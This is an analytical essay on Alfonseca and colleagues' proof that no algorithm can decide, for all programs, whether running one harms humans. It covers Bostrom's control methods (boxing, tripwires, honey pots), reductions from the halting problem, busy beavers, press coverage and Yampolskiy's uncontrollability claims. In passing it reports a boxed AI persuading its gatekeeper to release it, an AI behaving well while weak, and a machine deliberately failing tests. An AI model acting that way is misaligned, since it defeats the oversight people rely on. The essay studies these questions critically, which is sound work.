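# Alfonseca et al.'s computability argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

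## Containing a superintelligence, and problems no algorithm can solve

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. They conclude that total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds in practically every field, is impossible in principle. Few people doubt the theorem. The dispute is over how much one can infer from a limit on checking all possible programs about the AI systems that people might build.

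Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had already stated the theorem and proved it the same way in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint from July of that year. The six authors submitted an expanded version to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2020, and it appeared in January 2021 in volume 70, pages 65 to 76. Most of the changes are to the wording around the proof. In the abstract, for example, they changed "containment" to "total containment". They kept the title but added a much milder passage on approximate solutions, in which they accept that in practice the best anyone can hope for is an error rate as small as one likes but never zero.

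### The control problem

The question behind the paper comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave a large part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* to what he called the control problem. It is a form of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to act for it, but the agent may serve its own ends instead. In Bostrom's version, humans are the principal and the new superintelligence is the agent. Watching how it behaves is not enough, because a system with bad aims could behave well while it was weak.

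Bostrom sorts the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control has four main forms. Boxing limits contact between the AI and the outside world, either physically or by restricting the information that passes in and out. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, for instance through a reward that humans control. Stunting means running the AI on poor hardware or limiting its data. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, raises the concern that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little data. Tripwires are tests that run without the AI's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. The testers may add a "honey pot", a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

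Bostrom's methods of motivation selection include direct specification (writing ethical rules into the AI, as with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics), domesticity (teaching it to stay within certain constraints) and indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for finding better moral rules than its makers could write down). A fourth method, augmentation, starts from a benign system such as a human brain and makes it more capable. Good intentions can still backfire, and Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of an AI told to maximise happiness, which might find it most efficient to destroy all life on Earth and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. Whichever method the designers choose, they have to put it in place early because, according to a summary of Bostrom's book from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, a finished superintelligence might have such an advantage over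 humans that nobody could constrain it any more.

Boxing is the closest of these to containment in the everyday sense. An AI whose computer sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, can do no harm if nothing goes in or out. But to get any use from it, somebody has to open a channel, and every channel lets the AI affect the world. Even a person reading its answers is such a channel. In 2002 the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran experiments in which he played a boxed AI and talked a human gatekeeper into letting him out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested in 2012 that the operators could allow only yes-or-no answers, which is safer but less useful. He also advised against letting an AI out of the box under any circumstances.

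A reliable test would remove the trade-off. If a checker could determine with certainty whether running a program on a given input would hurt anyone, people could run the harmless programs freely and contain only the dangerous ones. Whether such a checker can exist is a question for computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do.

### Turing machines and decidable problems

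A proof about all algorithms needs an exact definition of an algorithm, and Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each with room for one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. Its program is a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has two states. In the first, the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and switches back. On a blank tape it writes 010101 and continues this pattern without end.

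Turing machines are simple, but most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, the assumption that for any computation an algorithm can carry out, there is a Turing machine that can do it too. Turing machines have unlimited memory and time, so if no Turing machine can compute something, no computer that anyone could build can compute it either. But a computation that is possible in theory may still need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

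A Turing machine's rules form a finite table, so one can write them as a string of symbols and put that string on another machine's tape. Turing used this to build a universal machine, which reads the description of any other Turing machine and its input, then carries out that machine's steps one by one. Ordinary computers do the same when they load a program as data. This matters here because the proof below has one program examine the text of another.

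A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with many possible instances, such as "is this number prime?" An algorithm solves the problem if it stops after a finite time with the right answer on every instance. The problem is decidable if such an algorithm exists and undecidable otherwise. An algorithm that gives a wrong answer or runs forever on even one instance does not solve the problem.

### The halting problem

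The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were a checker, Halts(P, x), that always finishes and always correctly outputs "yes" if program P stops on input x and "no" if it runs forever. We could then use it to write a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P as its input and does the following.

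1. Run Halts(P, P), to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
2. If the output is "yes", loop for ever.
3. If the output is "no", stop.

Suppose Contrary is run on its own text. If Halts(Contrary, Contrary) outputs "yes", step 2 sends Contrary into an endless loop, so "yes" was wrong. If it outputs "no", Contrary stops at step 3, so "no" was wrong. Halts has no other possible output. Anyone who had Halts could write Contrary in a few lines, so Halts cannot exist.

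Running P on x answers the question only if P stops. In that case, the simulation eventually reaches the last step, and the answer is "yes". If P never stops, the simulation never ends either, and the person waiting never learns that the answer is "no".

Alfonseca and colleagues credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, as textbooks usually do, but the attribution is more complicated, though this does not affect the proof. Turing's machines computed the digits of real numbers, so one that worked as intended never halted. He proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will go on producing digits for ever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, partly supports Jack Copeland's observation that the halting problem was named, and apparently first stated, in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing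 prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, reach what they call a nuanced conclusion about the credit.

The theorem rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it halts. People can still answer the question for a great many programs, singly or in whole families. A program with no loops, no backward jumps and no calls to itself always stops, and a checker can establish that by scanning the text. Software tools have handled much harder cases, proving that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish. Even when every known tool fails on a program, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", so one of two one-line programs prints it, though perhaps nobody knows which. But any halting-checker will fail on infinitely many cases, by giving a wrong answer or none.

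### Reduction and Rice's theorem

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, mathematicians can show that others are too by reduction, a proof that a solution to one problem would also solve another. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints a star. Given any program P and input x, one can write a new program that runs P on x, with P's own printing switched off, and then prints a star. The new program prints a star if and only if P stops on x. An algorithm that could decide whether any program prints a star could therefore also decide whether any program stops on a given input, which is impossible. A reduction must go in this direction, translating the old, undecidable problem into the new one. Alfonseca and colleagues prove their theorem with this construction, replacing the printing of a star with an act that harms humans.

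Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a general version of the result about stars. Hadzilacos (2024), in *Rice's Theorem*, sets out its modern form, which concerns the set of inputs that a Turing machine accepts, meaning those on which it stops and answers "yes". If some machines' sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether the set it accepts has that property. In looser terms, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of their input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

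Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a machine's input-output behaviour. It makes "accepts no input at all" undecidable, but it does not cover "has exactly 15 states", which anybody can decide by counting the states. Questions about how a machine runs, as opposed to which inputs it accepts, also fall outside the theorem, and only some of them are decidable. As Hadzilacos notes, an algorithm can decide whether a machine started on an empty tape ever moves its head to the left, but no algorithm can decide whether it halts.

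The proof is another reduction. Let G be a machine that has the property, and suppose that machines which accept nothing lack it. If they have it, the same argument works for the opposite property. Given P and x, we can build a machine that first runs P on x and then, if P stops, runs G on its own input. If P stops on x, the new machine accepts the same inputs as G and so has the property. If P runs forever, the new machine accepts nothing and lacks it. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide whether P stops on x. Rice said that the result concerns general methods and added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

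Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the restriction. They write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples. Taken literally, the claim is false, as the 15-state machines show. The error doesn't affect their main theorem, which they prove without Rice's theorem, though critics have objected that Rice's theorem already contained the core of their result.

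### An earlier argument about machine ethics

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler had already applied the halting problem to the conduct of machines in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014). They were responding to proposals to make armed robots ethical by programming the laws of war into them. They used variants of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In the first three variants, the difficulty is ordinary. Either both choices are bad, or the outcome depends on whether a villainess changes her mind, or the agent does not know that the switch she is pulling has rusted solid.

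The fourth variant removes those excuses. The same villainess, who now claims to have repented, builds an automatic control for the railway switch and hands over its complete source code. A robot must keep her in custody if the code would, on some input, send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The code determines the right choice, and the robot has all of the code, but Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm makes the right choice every time.

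The proof still works if the robot accepts only software that finishes quickly, which rules out endless loops. Given any program B and input y, one can write switch software that responds to a signal of length n by simulating B on y for n steps. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the train onto the workers' track. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone. With a suitably efficient simulator, the running time grows only in proportion to the length of the signal. Some signal sends the train onto the workers' track if and only if B stops on y, so a robot that could vet all such software could solve the halting problem.

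Englert and colleagues also pointed out that the robot itself can take the place of the switch software, which supports the suspicion that the moral behaviour of AIs may be hard to predict or verify. Alfonseca and colleagues later made a similar argument about superintelligence, without citing them. Englert and colleagues were more cautious about their result. They made no claim about whether a human guard could do better than the robot, and they accepted that the undecidable cases might be rare and artificial. They advised regulators to require producers of intelligent machines to submit, along with the software, a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it.

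## The authors' argument, step by step

Alfonseca and colleagues give the inspector the AI's complete program, the exact input it will receive, a clear definition of harm and any finite amount of computing time, so the argument does not depend on the AI being cunning or secretive. They then prove that no method of inspection gets every case right.

### The definitions

In the paper, a superintelligent machine is a programmable machine with a program R that can simulate a universal Turing machine. The machine receives an input D from the outside world, which the authors call the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output of R on D. This definition doesn't require intelligence, so a laptop with a robot arm would qualify if we ignore the limits on its memory.

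The authors call such a machine containable if some control strategy can block its actions whenever "there is a reason to predict" harm from R(D), and otherwise leave it free to act. The second condition is necessary because never switching the machine on would prevent harm but also make the machine useless.

The authors divide containment into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) outputs TRUE if running R on D will harm humans, and FALSE if it will not.
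- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It blocks R if the output is TRUE and lets R run if the output is FALSE.

They call the first the harming problem and the second the control problem, using the latter term much more narrowly than Bostrom does. The functions are also stricter than the definition of "containable", which allows a strategy that acts on good reasons to be wrong sometimes. Harm, the function the theorem is about, has to be right every time.

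The authors add that Harm would have to simulate R(D) in isolation so that the inspection itself hurts no one. This doesn't follow, because a checker can also analyze a program's text without running it. In the abstract, they call the necessary simulation impossible, which is imprecise because the simulation can always be run but may never end. Neither remark affects the proof, which rules out every algorithm for Harm, whether or not it uses simulation.

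### The proof of Theorem 1

The proof uses a short program, HaltHarm(T, I), which takes a Turing machine T and an input I for it, and does the following.

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() stands for some program that harms humans and takes a finite time. The kind of harm doesn't matter. Step 1 of HaltHarm, which runs T on I, is harmless in itself, because a Turing machine only reads and writes symbols on its own tape. If T stops on I, HaltHarm goes on to step 2, which runs HarmHumans() and harms humans. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches step 2. HaltHarm(T, I) therefore harms humans if and only if T stops on I.

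Theorem 1 is that the harming problem is undecidable. The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose the harming problem is decidable. Then there is an algorithm Harm(R, D) that always finishes, with the right answer, for every program R and input D.
2. It must then give the right answer when R is HaltHarm and D is the pair (T, I), for any T and I we choose.
3. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) outputs TRUE if and only if HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans.
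4. By the construction of HaltHarm, that happens if and only if T stops on I.
5. Harm therefore tells us, for every T and I, whether T stops on I. But no algorithm can do that, because the halting problem is undecidable. So Harm cannot exist.

Nobody runs HaltHarm at any point in this proof. Harm only receives its text, along with T and I.

The proof also gives slightly more than the theorem. R is HaltHarm throughout and only D changes, so no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether this one fixed program will do harm.

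Making the checker more intelligent does not help, because the proof applies to Harm as long as it is an algorithm, even if it is itself a superintelligence. In the 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated this with a cartoon about people who cannot build anything more powerful than their AI "#4" and decide to "take its word for it". They left the cartoon out of the journal version but still argued that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk.

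### An example with odd perfect numbers

A perfect number equals the sum of the smaller numbers that divide it exactly. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Every perfect number found so far is even. Let T be a program that goes through the odd numbers 3, 5, 7 and so on, adds up the smaller divisors of each, and stops if the total equals the number itself. T needs no input, so the input I can be blank.

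HaltHarm(T, I) now harms humans if and only if an odd perfect number exists. If we had Harm, we could run it on this program to find out whether one does, which mathematicians have tried to determine for centuries. Johnson's *perfectly odd* cites a 2012 result that there is no odd perfect number below 10^1500, so T would have to get past that point before it could stop. The question still seems to be open, since mathematicians were publishing on special cases in July 2026, for instance in *On odd perfect numbers with exactly one even exponent greater than 2* (2026).

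Many mathematicians suspect that odd perfect numbers do not exist. If they are right, this program never reaches its last line, a call to HarmHumans(), so it is harmless and Control would have to let it run. A sensible human guard would refuse to run it, but the authors' definition of containment doesn't allow Control to do the same.

The example would still work if somebody settled the question. Harm's output would have to match the answer, and we could replace the search in T with another whose outcome nobody knows. But no single example can prove the theorem, which is about whether Harm can work for every T and I.

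### From all programs to a superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca et al. introduce Assumption 2, which has three parts. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. The possible inputs D must include everything that a universal machine can run. The language of R must contain at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in a finite time.

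The authors base the first two parts on the claim that R and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex", which they consider consistent with Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". If a person can carry out any program by hand, a superintelligence presumably can carry out any program too.

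From this they derive Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable. The corollary can be read in two ways. It may mean that no algorithm for Control is right for every program and every input, which is true and doesn't require Assumption 2. The authors' own reason is that Control calls Harm, and Harm cannot exist. This leaves open whether somebody could write Control without calling Harm. But any correct Control would give us Harm, because we could find out whether R will do harm on D by checking whether Control would allow it to run. So a correct Control cannot exist either.

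The argument applies only to a Control that decides before the program starts, as the paper's does. A device that ran HaltHarm and cut the power when the program reached HarmHumans() wouldn't have to predict anything.

But the authors also claim that it is impossible to decide whether "a superintelligent machine R" in particular will harm humans in a scenario D. This argument fails as stated, because a program can meet Assumption 2 and still be safe.

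Suppose a program called Sandbox accepts every input and can simulate any Turing machine. It simulates the program its input describes, switches on a green light if the simulation ends, and sends no other command to the outside world. The language its programmers used may well include HarmHumans(), but Sandbox never executes it. Sandbox is therefore harmless on every input, and a checker for Sandbox alone only has to print FALSE. The authors' own proof also relies on simulation being harmless, since T can be any Turing machine, even a universal one, and running it hurts nobody.

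The argument does work for a program we can call Obey, which runs whatever program its input contains and really carries out every command, including HarmHumans(). For any program T and input I, we can write an input D that tells Obey to run T on I and then call HarmHumans(). Obey harms humans on that input if and only if T stops on I. So no algorithm can decide, for every D, whether Obey will do harm, even though Obey never changes.

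The corollary therefore needs a way to turn any question about whether a program halts into an input on which the superintelligence does harm exactly when that program halts. This is possible if the machine follows arbitrary instructions from its surroundings, but not if it never acts on harmful instructions, however intelligent it is. Someone would still have to show that it never acts on them.

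### Why a useful superintelligence might have to be general

Alfonseca and colleagues expected the objection that engineers can already use formal verification to prove mathematically that a particular program meets a stated specification. They acknowledge that people have used it in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. But they argue that it is useless for containing a superintelligence because it is only available for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs".

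Their reason is that the machines Bostrom has in mind would lose their value if they were restricted in this way. These machines would have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as input, and run programs written in Turing-complete languages, which can express any program a Turing machine can run. The authors say this "seems unavoidable" if the machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

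The point about languages is weak, because programmers write nearly all ordinary software in Turing-complete languages, and some of it is very easy to check. The point about usefulness is better. To deal with an epidemic, a machine would probably have to write and run new programs, for example to simulate the spread of the disease, and take in data that nobody had screened. That makes it hard to predict what it will compute. But Sandbox can also run any program. To get from generality to undecidable harm, the authors would have to show that a useful machine cannot keep the programs it runs separate from its actions in the world, but they don't discuss this.

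### The busy beaver comparison

The authors next try to convey how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it with a puzzle that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The puzzle concerns Turing machines that have n states, use only two symbols and start on a blank tape. Some of them run forever. Among those that stop, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most nonblank symbols on the tape. A related quantity, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before it stops.

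To confirm that a machine is a busy beaver, we have to know which of its rivals ever halt, which connects the puzzle to the halting problem. If we knew S(n), we could test any n-state machine by running it on a blank tape for S(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, or decide for every machine whether it is a busy beaver.

When the paper came out, mathematicians had identified the busy beavers only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. People believed that about 40 other five-state machines never stopped, but had not been able to prove it. AI programs are far larger than these machines, and the authors "believe it is reasonable to assume" that inspecting a superintelligence for harm is harder "from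 a computability point of view" than recognising a busy beaver.

The authors find this analogy convincing but offer no proof. In the strict sense of computability theory, it's also wrong if harm means reaching a call to HarmHumans(), as it does in their proof. With a halting-checker, we could solve the harming problem by asking whether a simulation of R(D) that stops only at that call ever stops. We could also find the busy beavers by discarding every machine that never stops and running the rest. Conversely, a solution to either problem would solve the halting problem. The harming and busy beaver problems are therefore equally hard in theory, and any difference must be practical.

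The five-state case no longer supports the comparison. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870, so the machine from 1989 is the champion. They collaborated online and completed the proof in 2024. It determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified all of it. This was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years. Georgi Georgiev, who had listed the 40 or so doubtful machines in 2003 under the name Skelet, is one of the authors.

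The six-state case is much harder. Alfonseca and colleagues gave the record as more than 10^36534 steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor called mxdys found a machine in June 2025 that takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The expression 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the number of tens in a second tower, whose value is the number of tens in a third, and the value of the third is the bound. The exact value of S(6) was still unknown in November 2026. To find it, mathematicians will have to determine whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops, which depends on the result of applying a simple arithmetical rule to a number repeatedly.

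For some somewhat larger machines, the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle whether the machine halts. The smallest known example appears to have 549 states, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) also relayed news of a 192-state machine, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that halts if and only if an alternative set theory called New Foundations contradicts itself.

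The authors are right that tiny programs can be extremely hard to predict. But an engineer who wants to know whether an AI is safe has only one program to analyze, and some say in how to write it, while busy beaver hunters must deal with every machine of a given size, including the most awkward ones. Alfonseca and colleagues added a remark to the 2021 text that supports this point. They explain that the busy beaver problem can be decided for any given n, but that the algorithms needed become more complex without limit as n grows.

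### What the authors concede

That remark is one of several qualifications missing from the preprint. Alfonseca and colleagues headed the main section "Containment is incomputable" in 2016, and in 2021 they added "Total" to the front of that heading. They also added a note that the halting theorem doesn't stop people from predicting what some programs will do. But they made the abstract's wording stronger, changing its description of the simulations needed for strict containment from "infeasible" in the preprint to "impossible" in the journal.

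They also changed the question that leads into the proof. In the preprint, they supposed that we had written down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies, and asked whether we could then guarantee containment. In the journal version, a superintelligence is already perfectly contained, and experts are testing it to decide whether to let it out. The question is whether the experts can be certain that it is harmless. This fits the theorem better, because Harm is a test and has nothing to do with how strong the containment is.

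Alfonseca and colleagues make their largest concession in the new passage on approximate solutions, which allows for an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate." They compare containment with checking source code, which is also incomputable in general, and point out that computer scientists have made progress on such problems by accepting approximate answers.

Even this weaker claim doesn't quite follow from the theorem. Any checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, but how often it errs depends on which programs people give it. For a restricted family of programs, the error rate can be zero. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make the error rate small for the programs that matter.

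The authors had also conceded, already in 2016, that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. The authors mention a 1965 story by Arthur C. Clarke in which the world's computers take over once the telephone network links them all. Yet people use their phones every day, confident "for all practical purposes" that they have not run into one of the troublesome cases.

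Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that we can be equally relaxed about a superintelligence, because machine learning lets programs adapt and makes their eventual behaviour harder to predict. This worry is reasonable, but it comes from the nature of machine learning, not from the halting problem. They say themselves that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

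## How the press reported the paper, and who drew stronger conclusions

The press release about the paper contained none of these concessions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2021) in Berlin, where Cebrian and Rahwan worked, published it on 11 January 2021 as *Computer Scientists: We Wouldn't Be Able to Control Superintelligent Machines*. The Max Planck Society, the institute's parent body, also published it under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The release described controlling such an AI as "fundamentally impossible".

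Theorem 1 is much narrower. It rules out an algorithm that decides, for every program and every input, whether harm will follow. The release replaced deciding with controlling, and all possible programs with one superintelligent AI. The theorem doesn't support either change. A zookeeper can keep a tiger in a cage without being able to predict everything it will do. And a superintelligent AI is a single program, which somebody may be able to check even though no method can check every program.

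A sentence near the end of the release comes closer to the theorem: "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world. The journal article uses the same phrase, but about "an arbitrary instance" of the problem. Without those words, a reader may well conclude that no algorithm can determine this for even one AI. The release also limits the result to "our current paradigm of computing", which suggests that a new kind of computer might help, but none would if the Church-Turing thesis is right. Quantum computers, for instance, are faster at some tasks, but a Turing machine can simulate them, so they cannot solve the halting problem either.

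The press office also repeated the paper's claim that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, which Alfonseca and colleagues derive from Rice's theorem. If superintelligence is a matter of input-output behaviour, the theorem does rule out a method that can read any program and decide whether it is superintelligent. But people rarely judge intelligence that way. They found out that computers had overtaken them at chess by playing against them, without analyzing every possible chess program. A machine could do badly on a test on purpose, but that problem is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

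### Rahwan's explanation

The release also quoted Rahwan as saying that an algorithm for commanding an AI not to destroy the world "could inadvertently halt its own operations". He said we would then not know whether the algorithm was still analyzing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI, which makes the algorithm "unusable".

Nothing in the proof corresponds to a checker that halts by accident. A checker is supposed to halt, and anyone can see when it has. The problem is a checker that keeps running, because the people waiting cannot tell whether it will ever answer. Rahwan may have meant this, since a checker that simulates the AI can run forever. But he leaves out the checker that always answers and is sometimes wrong.

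"Unusable" is also too strong. The operators could wait an hour and keep the AI switched off if no answer had come. This procedure would reject some harmless programs, so it would not count as containment in the paper's sense, but the operators could still use it.

### The news stories

Reporters were already writing about the preprint in 2016. That August, IMDEA Networks (2016), Fernández Anta's institute, reposted an article from Vice's technology site Motherboard. The reporter described the reduction correctly, then added a paradox that isn't in the proof, about simulating an AI that already simulates everything else. But the reporter also pointed out that this was "all theory", and that even if one algorithm cannot predict another, people may still be able to make an algorithm behave properly from the start. Specialists later made much the same objection. The article also mentions a 2014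 result on machine ethics, presumably that of Englert and colleagues, which the six authors didn't cite. Alfonseca still told the reporter that if anyone ever built a superintelligence, nobody could guarantee that people would be safe from it.

TNW's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn*, published the day after the release, is among the 2021 stories closest to the paper. Its headline is about containment algorithms, not control in general. The reporter kept the words "no single algorithm" and quoted the abstract's assumption about universal Turing machines. But the story misleadingly describes a containment algorithm that halts the AI "if its actions became harmful", which could also mean a monitor that watches a running program. The theorem doesn't rule out such a monitor.

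IEEE Spectrum put the claim about recognising superintelligence in its opening paragraphs, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That's the Good News* (2021). The reporter wrote that the research "quashes any hope" of detecting an unstoppable AI on the verge of its creation, although Alfonseca et al. had written only that we "may not" know. The reporter was more careful about the main result, writing that control "may be theoretically impossible".

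ScienceAlert covered the paper in January 2021 and ran a version of the story again in 2022. Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) preserves the original headline, "Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI". ScienceAlert's writer, David Nield, explained the halting problem well. In the 2022 text, he notes that we can know whether some specific programs stop, but that no method works for every program. He then concludes that, with any program written to stop AI from harming humans, it's "mathematically impossible for us to be absolutely sure either way". This doesn't follow, because people can still settle many particular cases.

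Nield also wrote that a superintelligent AI could hold every possible program in its memory at once. There are infinitely many programs, so no computer could do this. The mistake probably comes from the paper's abstract, which describes a superintelligence containing a program that "includes all the programs" a universal machine can execute. The argument requires only a machine that can run any program it receives.

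Nield also added that we cannot simulate an AI we don't comprehend. But computers routinely run programs that nobody understands, and in the proof, the checker has the AI's full program anyway. Mind Matters, a website sceptical of superintelligence, mistook Nield's article for the media release, so its readers would have taken this claim for the researchers' own explanation.

According to Mind Matters' *Two Computer Doomsday Scenarios*, the story reappeared on 18 September 2022 under the headline "Researchers Say It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI". It still referred to "the new paper", 20 months after publication. Mind Matters summed up the finding as a computer that "couldn't just be turned off", although the theorem is not about off switches. When the story returned in June 2023 as *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI*, Nield (2023)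 added ChatGPT to the opening and ended with the open letter in which Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause of at least six months in AI work. These additions made a result about all possible programs read like a comment on chatbots, though the mathematics had not changed.

TNW and ScienceAlert both left out the paper's passage on approximate solutions and small error rates. The coverage partly prompted *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

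### Alfonseca's emails to Synced

On 14 January 2021, the AI news site Synced published a story headlined "Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI? New Study Says 'No'". Alfonseca gave a milder answer in an email to the reporter: "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all."

He believed that the same would go for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs or robots as intelligent as people in a wide variety of fields. He argued that such systems would be equivalent to human beings, and asked whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. This analogy is not part of the proof. It is also less alarming than it sounds, because societies function with people whom nobody can fully control, though no single person has the power that people fear in a superintelligence.

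Alfonseca added that experts thought AGI might take another century or more, and that it might never come. In that case, he wrote, "our theorem will become just a theoretical exercise". The theorem doesn't depend on AGI, since it already applies to ordinary programs that can hurt people, but how much anyone should worry about it does.

Many AI researchers now expect AGI much sooner than he did, and few people would still set the question aside on the grounds that AGI is a century away.

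### Yampolskiy's case that nobody can fully control advanced AI

Yampolskiy, who had advised against ever letting an AI out of its box, draws a stronger conclusion than Alfonseca et al. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means. Alfonseca et al.'s theorem plays only a small part in his argument. He writes that they set out to prove that the containment problem is unsolvable and did so, "but only for ...". He had already made the same remark in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which came out five months before their journal article.

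Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym, because the passenger would benefit from a workout. As the AI relies more on its own judgment, it carries out fewer foolish orders, but people have less say. Yampolskiy concludes that we can give up some of either safety or control to get more of the other, but can never have both in full.

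To show that explicit control must fail, he imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has violated the order. The argument is correct but doesn't prove much, because no machine can follow a contradictory order, and a car that fails to follow one endangers nobody.

Most of his case is a long collection of impossibility results, many of which have nothing to do with the halting problem. One is that an AI cannot work out what people want just by observing what they do, because any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them. Somebody who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Somebody would have to supply the AI with further assumptions about how people make choices. Another result is Arrow's theorem, that no voting system can combine individual rankings into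 one ranking for society while meeting a few conditions that seem fair. An AI meant to serve all of humanity would face the same difficulty.

Yampolskiy uses a theorem from control theory by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which states that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one.

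These results matter even for a carefully designed AI, so a way around the halting problem would not dispose of them. But most of them rule out only a perfect or fully general solution, and even a large number of such results doesn't show that people cannot get close. Yampolskiy replies that close is not good enough when human extinction is at stake, because there "is no such thing as partial safety". He is not entirely consistent about this, since he also accepts that if we gave up some capability for some control, the resulting system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

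He also tries to answer the objection about arbitrary programs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that we don't have to control an arbitrary machine, as if it had come from outer space, because we can choose what to build. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but doubts that it will work out that way. He notes that a machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS may draw more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there up to 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, they are equivalent to 1,000 people against roughly 10,000, so they have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. That leaves a 91% chance of "having to deal with an arbitrary AI".

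The estimate is very rough, since attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to who will build such a system, or how carefully. "Arbitrary" also has a different meaning here than in Theorem 1, where it means that the checker has to work for every program. An AI whose makers neglected safety is still one particular program, and the theorem leaves open whether anyone can check it. Yampolskiy's point is still reasonable as a practical worry, because developers who only look for programs that work may well end up with one that is very hard to check.

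### From impossibility to policy

Yampolskiy has also written for general readers. In the Time magazine article *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, he and Barten urged AI researchers and entrepreneurs to at least keep the public informed about the risks.

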